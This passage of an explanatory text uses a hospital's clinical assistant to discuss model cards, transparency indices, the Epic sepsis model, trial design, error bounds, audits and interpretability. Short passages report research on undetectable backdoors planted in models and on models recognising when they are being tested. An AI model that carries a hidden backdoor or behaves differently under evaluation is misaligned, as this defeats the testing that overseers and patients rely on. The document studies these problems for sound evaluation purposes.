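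### How complete the documents are

The largest body of evidence comes from the website Hugging Face. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the site as it stood in October 2022. Only 43 per cent of its 74,970 models had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. Of the 32,111 cards, 74.3 per cent had a section on training, 17.4 per cent had one on limitations and 15.4 per cent had one on evaluation. Among the hundred most downloaded models, 39 per cent of cards covered limitations and 47 per cent covered evaluation. Of the cards with a section on uses, only 8.1 per cent mentioned uses to avoid in that section.

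Developers thus document what they did more readily than what could go wrong. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that roughly 60 per cent of cards state out-of-scope uses, but its sample of only 100 is weak evidence that the habit has changed. Erfan and colleagues found a mean model-card coverage of 19.51 per cent in component lists, which suggests that it hasn't changed much.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024 and found risk-related sections in 64,116 of them, or 14 per cent. About 85 per cent of these sections had no substance, in most cases because the developer had left the template's request for risk information unanswered. That left 9,668 cards, about 2 per cent of the total, that discussed risk, and many of those repeated text from other cards.

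Rao and colleagues then compared the risks that developers mentioned with 869 incidents in a public database. A language model sorted both into the same categories.

| Category of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and limits of the system | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
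| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

Developers write mostly about faults they can find by testing the model, and much less about what people might do with it. Investors are no better warned, since about half of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to companies' filings involved a type of risk the company had never disclosed. The 4 per cent figure is a share of the risks mentioned in cards, while the 22 per cent figure is a share of incidents in a database built from press reports, which has the bias towards newsworthy harms described earlier. The gap between them therefore doesn't measure how many misuses developers failed to foresee. The last row is the most worrying for the hospital because it includes overreliance on AI in sensitive fields such as healthcare, which developers hardly mention and the press seldom reports.

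The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that make general-purpose models out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build, test and distribute the models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report that thirteen companies scored an average of 41. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while the image company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI scored 14 each.

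The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators for 2025, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) acknowledges. They also scored xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time, and the last two averaged about 30. Without these four companies the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for nearly half of the fall. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to compile reports for six of the thirteen, including the French company Mistral, whose score dropped from 55 to 18. A company that doesn't take part may lose points for facts it would otherwise have disclosed.

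Some of the decline is real. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used in training, but in 2025 it did not. Companies that signed the EU's code scored slightly higher than the rest, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. This doesn't show that the code made them more open, since companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

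No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. If a company advertises a high score on medical exam questions, a hospital can't tell how much of that score is due to the answers being in the training data.

### Do documents change what people do?

Liang and colleagues ran an experiment on this. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards, averaging about 600 words, for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The researchers compared each model's weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after it got its card. For a control group, they randomly drew 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

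effect = (change in downloads with new cards) − (change in downloads without new cards)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups, such as a general rise in traffic. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent with new cards and 2.4 per cent without, so the estimated effect was about zero. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5), while the control group showed no significant change.

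Liang and colleagues suggest that the American Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. The holiday doesn't explain much of the difference between the batches, because they uploaded the second only a week later and its three weeks also included the holiday. With so few models, chance could have produced the difference. A cautious reading is that a good card sometimes makes a model more popular.

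More downloads don't mean better use. A model card can succeed by leading someone not to use a model, for example if a hospital reads that it has never been tested on children and chooses another. Liang and colleagues would have counted that as a lost download, and they didn't track how people used the models they downloaded.

The hospital could test this more directly by giving the assistant's card to the clinicians in half of its departments, chosen at random, and counting requests for diagnoses in all departments over the next two months. A third group might see one line beside the text box, such as "Nobody has tested this assistant on diagnosis." The line might well work better than the card, because clinicians would read it just before typing.

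### Objections and remedies

Developers have a reason to describe their own products favourably, and even an honest company chooses which tests to run and what result counts as dangerous. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi accepts Anthropic's judgement about biological weapons in the card for its November models but rejects its conclusion that the models had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. He cites an estimate by METR, an outside evaluation group, that AI was making AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. The estimate was for a different internal model, which he considers reasonably close in capability. The dispute shows that one benefit of a self-written card is that outsiders can check it against other evidence.

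Outside evaluators can also examine a system themselves. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which assessors interview everyone from managers to the people affected, inspect data and test results, and grade the system against best practice. Kim and colleagues tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large firm and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, and interviewed six experts about the process. The results were encouraging, but the researchers were testing their own process, and they call their evidence early. They also note that few evaluation methods come with any evidence that they work.

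Much of evaluators' funding comes from people connected with the industry. In its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, discloses that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. These donations had no conditions attached, and Transluce took no money from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations. A hospital can weigh an evaluator's findings better when it has such figures, so it should ask for them.

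Cards also go out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. The company had previously rated it very low, but became less certain after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations came to light. Surveys of cards also go out of date. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models behind the 2025 index, including Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which their makers have since replaced several times.

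Machine-readable fields help with this. If the card gives the model's version in a fixed field, a program can compare it every night with the version in use and alert the hospital when they differ. Structured fields can also make it harder to give vague answers. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) proposes a form in which anyone who states that a dataset served a purpose must also say where the documentation describes this and justify the answer. Gebru and colleagues did not want datasheets automated, because they hoped answering the questions by hand would make creators think.

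The Hugging Face cards suggest that each side is right about different fields. Few cards gave the environmental impact of training, but where they did, software had filled in about 85 per cent of the sections, using figures it could measure. Software cannot measure which uses a developer should warn against, and nearly 53,000 of the cards that Rao and colleagues collected still had the template's request for risk information in place of an answer. The assistant's provider could safely automate the version numbers and test scores in its card, but a person should write the list of excluded uses.

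Many people who use a system never open its card. Busy clinicians are unlikely to read a long report covering weapons, surveillance and software agents to find out whether they may ask the system about a rash. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that companies should first ask whom a disclosure is for and which decisions it should inform. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which publishes disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it, but their advice is sensible. A hospital's safety officer can read the whole card and reduce it to a few rules for clinicians.

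Legal liability could make statements in cards more reliable. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models for giving incorrect or misleading information in response to its formal requests. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* describes a US bill under which the Federal Trade Commission would set disclosure rules for general-purpose models and treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices. Developers would have to disclose, among other things, their models' precautions for health care questions. Punishing only false statements could backfire, because companies' lawyers would advise them to write less. The penalty therefore has to come with a duty to answer particular questions, as in the bill.

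None of these remedies addresses a behaviour that nobody has found. If the assistant's language model handles one rare drug name badly and the fault goes unnoticed, an honest provider can't list it, an outside assessor may miss it, and a court would find no false statement. A provider can still document which requests it tried when searching for faults, how many times, in which languages and with which safeguards on.

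### Reading a card against a proposed use

A hospital can sort each part of a proposed use into one of three classes: covered, excluded or silent. The procedure takes five steps.

1. Before opening the card, describe the use under the same headings as a purpose statement.
2. Check that the card describes the version and configuration in use. Results for the language model alone don't cover the assistant.
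3. Mark a part as covered only if the provider states that it is intended and gives a test result from similar conditions.
4. Mark it as excluded if the provider rules it out, even if another page reports a good score.
5. Mark everything else as silent, and send the provider a question about each silent part. Until there is an answer, treat the use as unsupported.

The term "out of scope" needs care in step 4. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes a separate scope field for known problems that the producer can't or doesn't intend to fix, such as a model's lack of protection against malicious instructions hidden in its input. A hospital that finds such an entry has learned about a weakness that may affect every use of the system, including the intended ones.

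It is normal for documentation not to mention a particular use, and the omission need not mean that the provider is hiding something. *Data Cards* (2022), a template for documenting datasets, asks only for known suitable and unsuitable uses because nobody can list them all. But if readers assume that any unmentioned use is allowed, the least informative card will appear to allow the most uses. *AI Data Development* (2025) avoids this problem by scoring dataset documents so that a clearly stated purpose earns one point, a vague one earns nothing and a missing one loses a point.

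Suppose a consultant, after forming her own opinion, wants the assistant to list possible causes of an adult outpatient's symptoms. The documentation covers recording and transcription, since the provider tested them on such patients, but it excludes listing causes, which rules out that use for now. If the provider later withdrew the exclusion without publishing a trial, the documentation would be silent on the list, and the consultant would still have no evidence that it was safe to use. A high score on medical exam questions in the language model's own card wouldn't provide that evidence, because exam questions state the relevant facts clearly, while a transcript may lack a key symptom that the patient forgot to mention.

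## Testing a system for a use it was not built for

The consultant who wants a list of possible causes needs evidence that the assistant can produce one safely. The provider may offer her a good result from another hospital, which is much cheaper than running a trial at her own. American hospitals relied on evidence from elsewhere when they adopted the Epic sepsis model, and an outside test later showed that this evidence did not hold for at least one of them.

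### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and delays in treatment lead to deaths. Epic released its sepsis model in 2018 to help clinicians spot cases early. The model computes a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it and, unlike the consultant, used it for the purpose Epic had sold it for.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the scores against 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The COMPAS violence scale fell short of 0.70 on the same measure. Epic's internal documents and other data it had reported gave the sepsis model an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction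 model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The study's totals at the alert threshold that Michigan used are as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

A nurse who answered every alert would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis, and the model would still have missed two thirds of the cases. Of the 843 patients it caught, only 183 had not already received antibiotics in time. Of the patients for whom the model raised no alert, about 95 per cent did not have sepsis, only slightly more than the 93 per cent of all patients who never developed it.

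Epic replied that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model. It also said Michigan's threshold was low, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and recommended a higher one for ward doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases. The AUC would have stayed the same, because it covers all thresholds. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, because a model fitted to local patients may well do better.

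Epic's figures differed from Michigan's partly because the two defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise and of little use to doctors. Results also varied across other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in outside tests of the model.

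A later Michigan study examined when the model's predictions were correct. Over the whole hospital stay, the model was 87 per cent accurate, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Accuracy fell to 62 per cent when the researchers used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent with only data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspects that some of the data reflect doctors' own suspicions. If a doctor orders a test because she fears sepsis, and the order raises the score, the higher score reflects what she already thinks.

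### The revised model at four health systems

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results came out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version, released in 2022, uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and each hospital can fine-tune it on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it first.

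| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. But Michigan needed a threshold as low as 14 to catch 60 per cent of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. A hospital therefore can't rely on another hospital's results to set its alarm, even when both use the same product for the same disease.

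On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of the hospital's cases that the model catches at the chosen threshold from 60 per cent to about 42 per cent.

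Wong, Currey and colleagues also point out that the alerts may have influenced the results. They counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Sepsis rates did not rise after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives.

### A trial of the assistant's diagnoses

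The hospital has written down the use it wants to test, but it also has to define a correct answer. It could count a diagnosis as correct if two specialists who haven't seen the assistant's list agree on it after reading the patient's record three months later. Using the consultant's first diagnosis as the standard would be easier, but the hospital would then count the assistant as right whenever it repeated her mistake.

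Staff then collect local cases, which should include every eligible patient over several months because doctors who pick examples tend to remember the clear ones. Wiens's suspicion about the sepsis model applies here too. If the consultant says during the visit that she wants to rule out a blood clot and the assistant lists one, it may only be repeating her. To check for this, testers can run each transcript twice, once in full and once without the doctor's remarks about possible causes, and compare the lists.

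The number of cases the hospital needs for the test depends on the rarest thing it has to measure. If 2 per cent of patients have a serious disease, 3,000 consultations will include only about 60 of them. If the list names the disease for 54 of those 60, the measured share is 90 per cent, but the true share could be from about 80 to 95 per cent. The hospital may have to add known cases from its archive to narrow that range.

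How much error is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that in every 1,000 consultations, the list helps doctors catch four serious diseases they would have missed, leads them to abandon one correct diagnosis of a serious disease, and prompts 60 unnecessary scans. The net gain is three diseases caught for 60 unnecessary scans, or one for every 20. The list is worth having if the hospital considers a missed disease worse than 20 unnecessary scans. The hospital should decide this before it sees the results, while nobody knows which answer would justify using the assistant.

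The trial should start silently, with the assistant producing lists that no clinician sees. This protects patients and keeps the lists from influencing the diagnoses that testers compare them with. The four health systems could not test both sepsis models this way, because they already relied on the alerts for patient care. The hospital can if it stops clinicians from asking the assistant for diagnoses, as some already do, or at least records their requests.

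If the silent results are good enough, the hospital can test the system and its users together. It shows consultants a list in randomly chosen consultations and compares the final diagnoses with those from the other consultations. A list that is right 85 per cent of the time could still do harm if consultants who are right 90 per cent of the time defer to it, so testers should also count how often a consultant gives up a correct opinion after reading the list.

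The results apply to the version tested. The hospital should keep the transcripts and rerun them whenever the provider changes the speech recogniser, language model, prompt or filter, since even narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on unrelated requests. It should also add some new cases each time, in case the provider has adjusted the system to do well on the old ones. A change to the language model, or to the way the list appears on the screen, would justify repeating the part of the test that involves users.

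### What a clean test shows

Suppose the hospital reviews 3,000 consultations and finds no dangerous error. The 95 per cent upper bound is the error rate *p* at which the chance of *n* independent cases all going well falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who read about operations with no complications. For 3,000 consultations the bound is 0.1 per cent, so there could be up to 1,000 dangerous errors per million. One error among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.16 per cent.

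Independent cases are hard to obtain. If 60 doctors contribute 50 consultations each and one doctor mumbles, the assistant may make the same mistake in many of that doctor's notes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a standard correction that divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 3.45, so the 3,000 consultations count as about 870 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 0.34 per cent. Kaur treats this as an approximation and prefers a statistical model of the grouping.

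Kaur also calculates when a clean result is worth reporting. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark for language models, contains 520 harmful requests. A model that gave harmful answers to 1 per cent of such requests would pass all 520 only 0.5 per cent of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. A model with a rate of one in 1,000 would pass 59 per cent of the time. Kaur therefore thinks that critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether are wrong about common harms, but that benchmarks of this size can't rule out rare ones.

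The number of cases a test needs also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe system is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator starts out undecided between two harm rates, one half the other. If the higher rate is 1 per cent, 915 cases without harm are enough to justify release. If it is 0.01 per cent, the regulator needs 92,097.

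### Failures nobody has seen yet

Developers can often fix a failure once they have seen it, so they may care more about the chance of a new kind of failure than about the total error rate. The classic Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases tested. If testers of the assistant see six kinds of error exactly once each in 3,000 consultations, the estimated chance that the next consultation brings a new kind is 6/3,000, or 0.2 per cent.

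The usual confidence bounds on this estimate assume that testers fix the number of cases in advance. In practice, testers check the estimate as they go and stop when it seems low enough, so they are likely to stop when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a bound that holds no matter when the testers stop.

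The method works like a bet. A gambler starts with £1 and bets that fewer than 1 per cent of cases bring a new kind of failure. With the largest allowed bet, each case without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.01, and each case with one multiplies it by 0.01. If the true chance is 1 per cent or more, the game is at best fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching £20. Reaching £20 is therefore good evidence that the chance has fallen below 1 per cent. It takes 302 cases in a row without a new kind of failure.

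The method averages over bets of every size because one new failure would take almost all of the gambler's money. It also averages over different starting points, because the chance of finding a new kind of failure falls as testers discover more kinds. With this averaging, testers need more than 302 cases. Li, Hays and colleagues got tighter bounds with this method on records of real sessions with coding agents than they did by correcting the Good–Turing estimate for repeated checks.

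### A use missing from the sample

The 3/n rule and the bet both assume that the test cases resemble later use, although Li, Hays and colleagues can also adjust for a difference whose form the testers know. Suppose that none of the 3,000 consultations involved an interpreter, but 5 per cent of next year's will. Let *w* be the share of consultations with an interpreter, *q* the error rate in those, and *p* the error rate in the rest. The overall error rate is

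(1 − w)p + wq

The test shows that *p* is probably below 0.1 per cent, but it puts no limit on *q*. If *q* were 100 per cent, the overall rate could be as high as 5.1 per cent, or 51,000 errors in a million consultations, compared with the apparent limit of 1,000 from the 3/n rule. Testing another 30,000 consultations without interpreters would lower the limit on *p* but still put no limit on *q*. Similarly, if clinicians asked only for notes during the test, even a perfect result would be no evidence about diagnoses.

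Testers who argue that the untested cases are similar to the tested ones need evidence. Kaur compared the requests in two widely used safety benchmarks with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark requests were more than three times as close to one another as to the real messages. The real messages came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks may still resemble what attackers type.

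### The limits of asking questions

Better sampling can't cover everything a user might type. A request of 20 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take 10⁸⁰ forms. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try. If the assistant goes wrong only when a patient mentions a certain brand of medicine, which happens in one consultation in a million, a random sample of 3,000 consultations has a 0.3 per cent chance of including such a case.

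Some models can also recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve language models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and the models did so with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.89. The researchers did not measure whether the models behave differently when tested. The hospital can reduce the risk that a model recognises its test by using real recordings and sending its requests through the same text box that clinicians use.

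Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main levels of access that auditors may have.

| Access | What the auditor gets | An example with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Chosen inputs and the resulting outputs | Count how often the list omits a serious disease |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | See how close the model came to naming another disease |
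| White-box | Weights, internal activity and the ability to fine-tune | Calculate which changes to a transcript are most likely to cause an error |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results | Check whether the training notes included children |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing can mislead because it does not separate the components. Suppose the assistant declines to give a diagnosis. A tester who sees only the output can't tell whether the language model declined or the filter blocked its answer, so they can't predict what would happen if the filter failed. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

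Companies often worry that auditors with white-box access could leak the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their programs on the company's servers without being able to copy the model, or having them work on site under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access, because this shows how the actual system behaves. The two positions are compatible, and the hospital has good reason to start with the finished assistant. An auditor with the language model's weights but no access to the product would miss errors that come from the speech recogniser or the prompt. The provider only rents the model, so it can't share the weights, but it can share its own test results and a copy of the assistant with the filter switched off. Testing that copy would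 answer the question about refusals.

### What can be proved

Formal verification is an attempt to prove that a network's output has a certain property for every input in a given range. For example, a tiny network might have two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1. One unit outputs *a* − *b* if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Another unit does the same with *b* − *a*, and the network adds the two results. The property to prove is that the sum never exceeds 1.

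A quick method bounds each unit separately. Neither can output more than 1, so the sum can't exceed 2, which is correct but too loose. An exact method splits the inputs into cases. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, the second unit outputs 0 and the sum is a − b, which is at most 1. If *b* is larger, the first unit outputs 0 and the sum is b − a, which is also at most 1. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, which testing can't do.

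There can be too many cases to check. Each unit is either on or off, so a network with *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a large language model has far more units. Verification programs can often rule out many cases at once, but the general problem is NP-complete, and every known method can take impractically long on large networks in the worst case. Faster methods can handle larger networks, but their bounds tend to get looser with each layer.

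To verify a property, someone also has to state it in mathematical terms. This is possible for "adding this much noise to the recording does not change the transcript" but not for "the list contains the right disease", because no formula defines the right disease for every patient. The hospital would get more from verifying the code that programmers wrote around the models. A programmer may well be able to prove that the link to the record system never files a note without a doctor's approval, whatever the language model produces.

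A malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in a model, which is a secret way to change its output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a backdoor can be made undetectable by any practical test from outside. It also proves that, for certain training methods, even someone with the weights and training data can't detect the backdoor. The proof concerns deliberate sabotage and does not imply that accidental faults are equally well hidden. But it gives the hospital another reason to replace the search model of unknown origin, even if that model passes every test.

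## Looking inside a learned component

Suppose a patient mentions a swollen calf, the consultant says aloud that she wants to rule out a blood clot, and the assistant puts a clot first on its list. Testers would rerun the transcript without her remark only if they already suspected that the assistant repeats what doctors say. Examining the calculations inside the language model might reveal a dependence nobody suspected. But this is slow, specialised work, so it makes sense to check first whether a model that people can read would work well enough.

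### Models that people can read

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain why the project rejected its most accurate models, neural networks. On one dataset the networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that gives each input one weight and adds up the results. Another method, less accurate than the networks, produced written rules, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

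The rule was true of the patients in the data. Hospitals usually sent people with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied people with asthma the care that had kept those patients alive.

No accuracy test on those records could have caught the mistake. Suppose that 5 per cent of such patients die in intensive care and 20 per cent would die at home. The records show only the 5 per cent rate, so a model that predicts 5 per cent passes. A silent trial would also miss the error, because doctors would still send these patients to intensive care. A trial in which doctors acted on the predictions would reveal it, but only after patients with asthma had died at home. Anyone with medical training who read the rule could see the danger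 before it harmed a patient, which weakens the argument that trials can replace understanding.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned, for instance about pregnant women, who may also get more aggressive treatment. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

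Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a model of this form:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here *y* is the outcome, β₀ is a constant, and *g* converts a probability into a risk score. Each *fⱼ* is a curve that shows how many points one input, such as age, adds to the score. Each *fᵢⱼ* does the same for a pair of inputs, which people can read as a coloured map. The pneumonia model has 46 curves and 10 maps, few enough for a doctor to look at all of them. Its asthma curve shows a lower risk for patients with asthma, as the old rule did, and an expert can delete or redraw the curve.

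The curves also revealed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. The 1990s team had not known about the chest pain pattern because the rule-learning method had produced no rule about it, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a later talk.

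These models gave up no accuracy in the two medical tasks that Caruana and colleagues tried.

| Method | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves and pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests (hard to read) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (hard to read) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The table includes no neural network, but the earlier networks beat logistic regression by only about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, so they would score roughly the same as the model with curves and pairs.

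Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the unrepaired pneumonia model is a good one for a health insurer. An insurer wants to forecast deaths under the care that patients normally get, and under that care people with asthma die less often. The model needs repair only when a hospital uses it to choose the care. A vague purpose statement such as "predicts the risk of death from pneumonia" would cover both uses, even though the asthma curve is dangerous when the model guides care.

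Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain unreadable ones. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to it and could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposal to ban unreadable models from decisions that deeply affect lives unless the deployer proves that no readable model is about as accurate. Few unreadable models would pass, since it is very hard to prove that no comparable readable model exists. A more practical rule would require deployers to make a serious attempt at a readable model and publish how the two compare.

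Readable models perform competitively when each input means something to a person, like age or heart rate. A digital recording typically has thousands of numbers per second of speech, and a curve for any one of them would mean nothing to a person. Nobody knows how to transcribe a conversation or write a clinical note with 56 curves and maps. The hospital could still use a readable model for part of the job. The language model would extract a list of symptoms from the transcript, the doctor would correct the list, and a readable model would turn it into risk scores. The extraction would remain opaque, but the doctor could check the list because they were in the room.

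### Scoring the inputs

For models that can't be replaced, the most direct method is input attribution, which scores each input by its influence on one output. Many versions use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) gives the example of a model that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is its two weights, w₁ and w₂.

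That is already enough to distinguish the three versions of the earlier toy model that fit the training examples equally well. A tester who saw the weights −7 and 10 would expect strange behaviour when the two inputs differ.

Gradients are less informative in a large network because they describe only what happens close to one input. For example, suppose a model outputs *a* + *b*, capped at 1. If *a* and *b* are both 1, a small change to either leaves the output at 1, so both inputs have a gradient of zero even though together they produced the result.

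For a picture, the scores form a saliency map, which highlights the parts that mattered most. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks on such maps. In the first, the tester replaces the model's trained weights with random ones. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend on anything the model learned. In the second, the tester trains another model on the same pictures with shuffled labels, which leaves nothing sensible to learn, so the map should change here too. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods, including Guided Backpropagation, produced maps that depended on neither the weights nor the training data.

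*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticized these checks, finding that the outcome of the random-weights check depends on the pictures used. When the researchers used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the right answer, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. They also point out that the correct map is generally unknown. A method may therefore work on other tasks even if it fails a check, and passing is only a minimum requirement.

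For the patient with the swollen calf, testers could use attribution to score each word of the transcript. A high score for the consultant's remark and a low one for "calf" would suggest that the assistant was repeating the consultant. Testers should then delete the remark to confirm this, so the main benefit of attribution is to narrow perhaps 2,000 words to the few worth deleting. The scores apply only to that consultation and that output, so the hospital can't use them to predict what the model would do with another patient or another kind of request.

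### Probes

While a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from these numbers. To build one that detects requests for a diagnosis, a developer could collect 500 such requests and 500 requests for shorter notes or letters, record the numbers *h* from one layer, and fit

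p = σ(w·h + b)

where *p* is the estimated probability that the request is for a diagnosis, *w* and *b* are the probe's weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The language model computes *h* anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. It might also catch rewordings that a filter based on a list of forbidden words would miss.

A probe detects only what someone has thought to label, and it can also learn the wrong thing. If all the diagnosis requests in the sample end in a question mark and none of the others do, the probe may detect question marks instead of diagnosis requests.

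Even a good probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. A probe might detect the patient's sex from the numbers in one layer even if the model would list the same diagnoses for a man and a woman. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the numbers in the direction of *w* and see whether the output changes. The assistant's provider can't do any of this with a language model it only rents, so it would have to ask the model company.

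### Superposition

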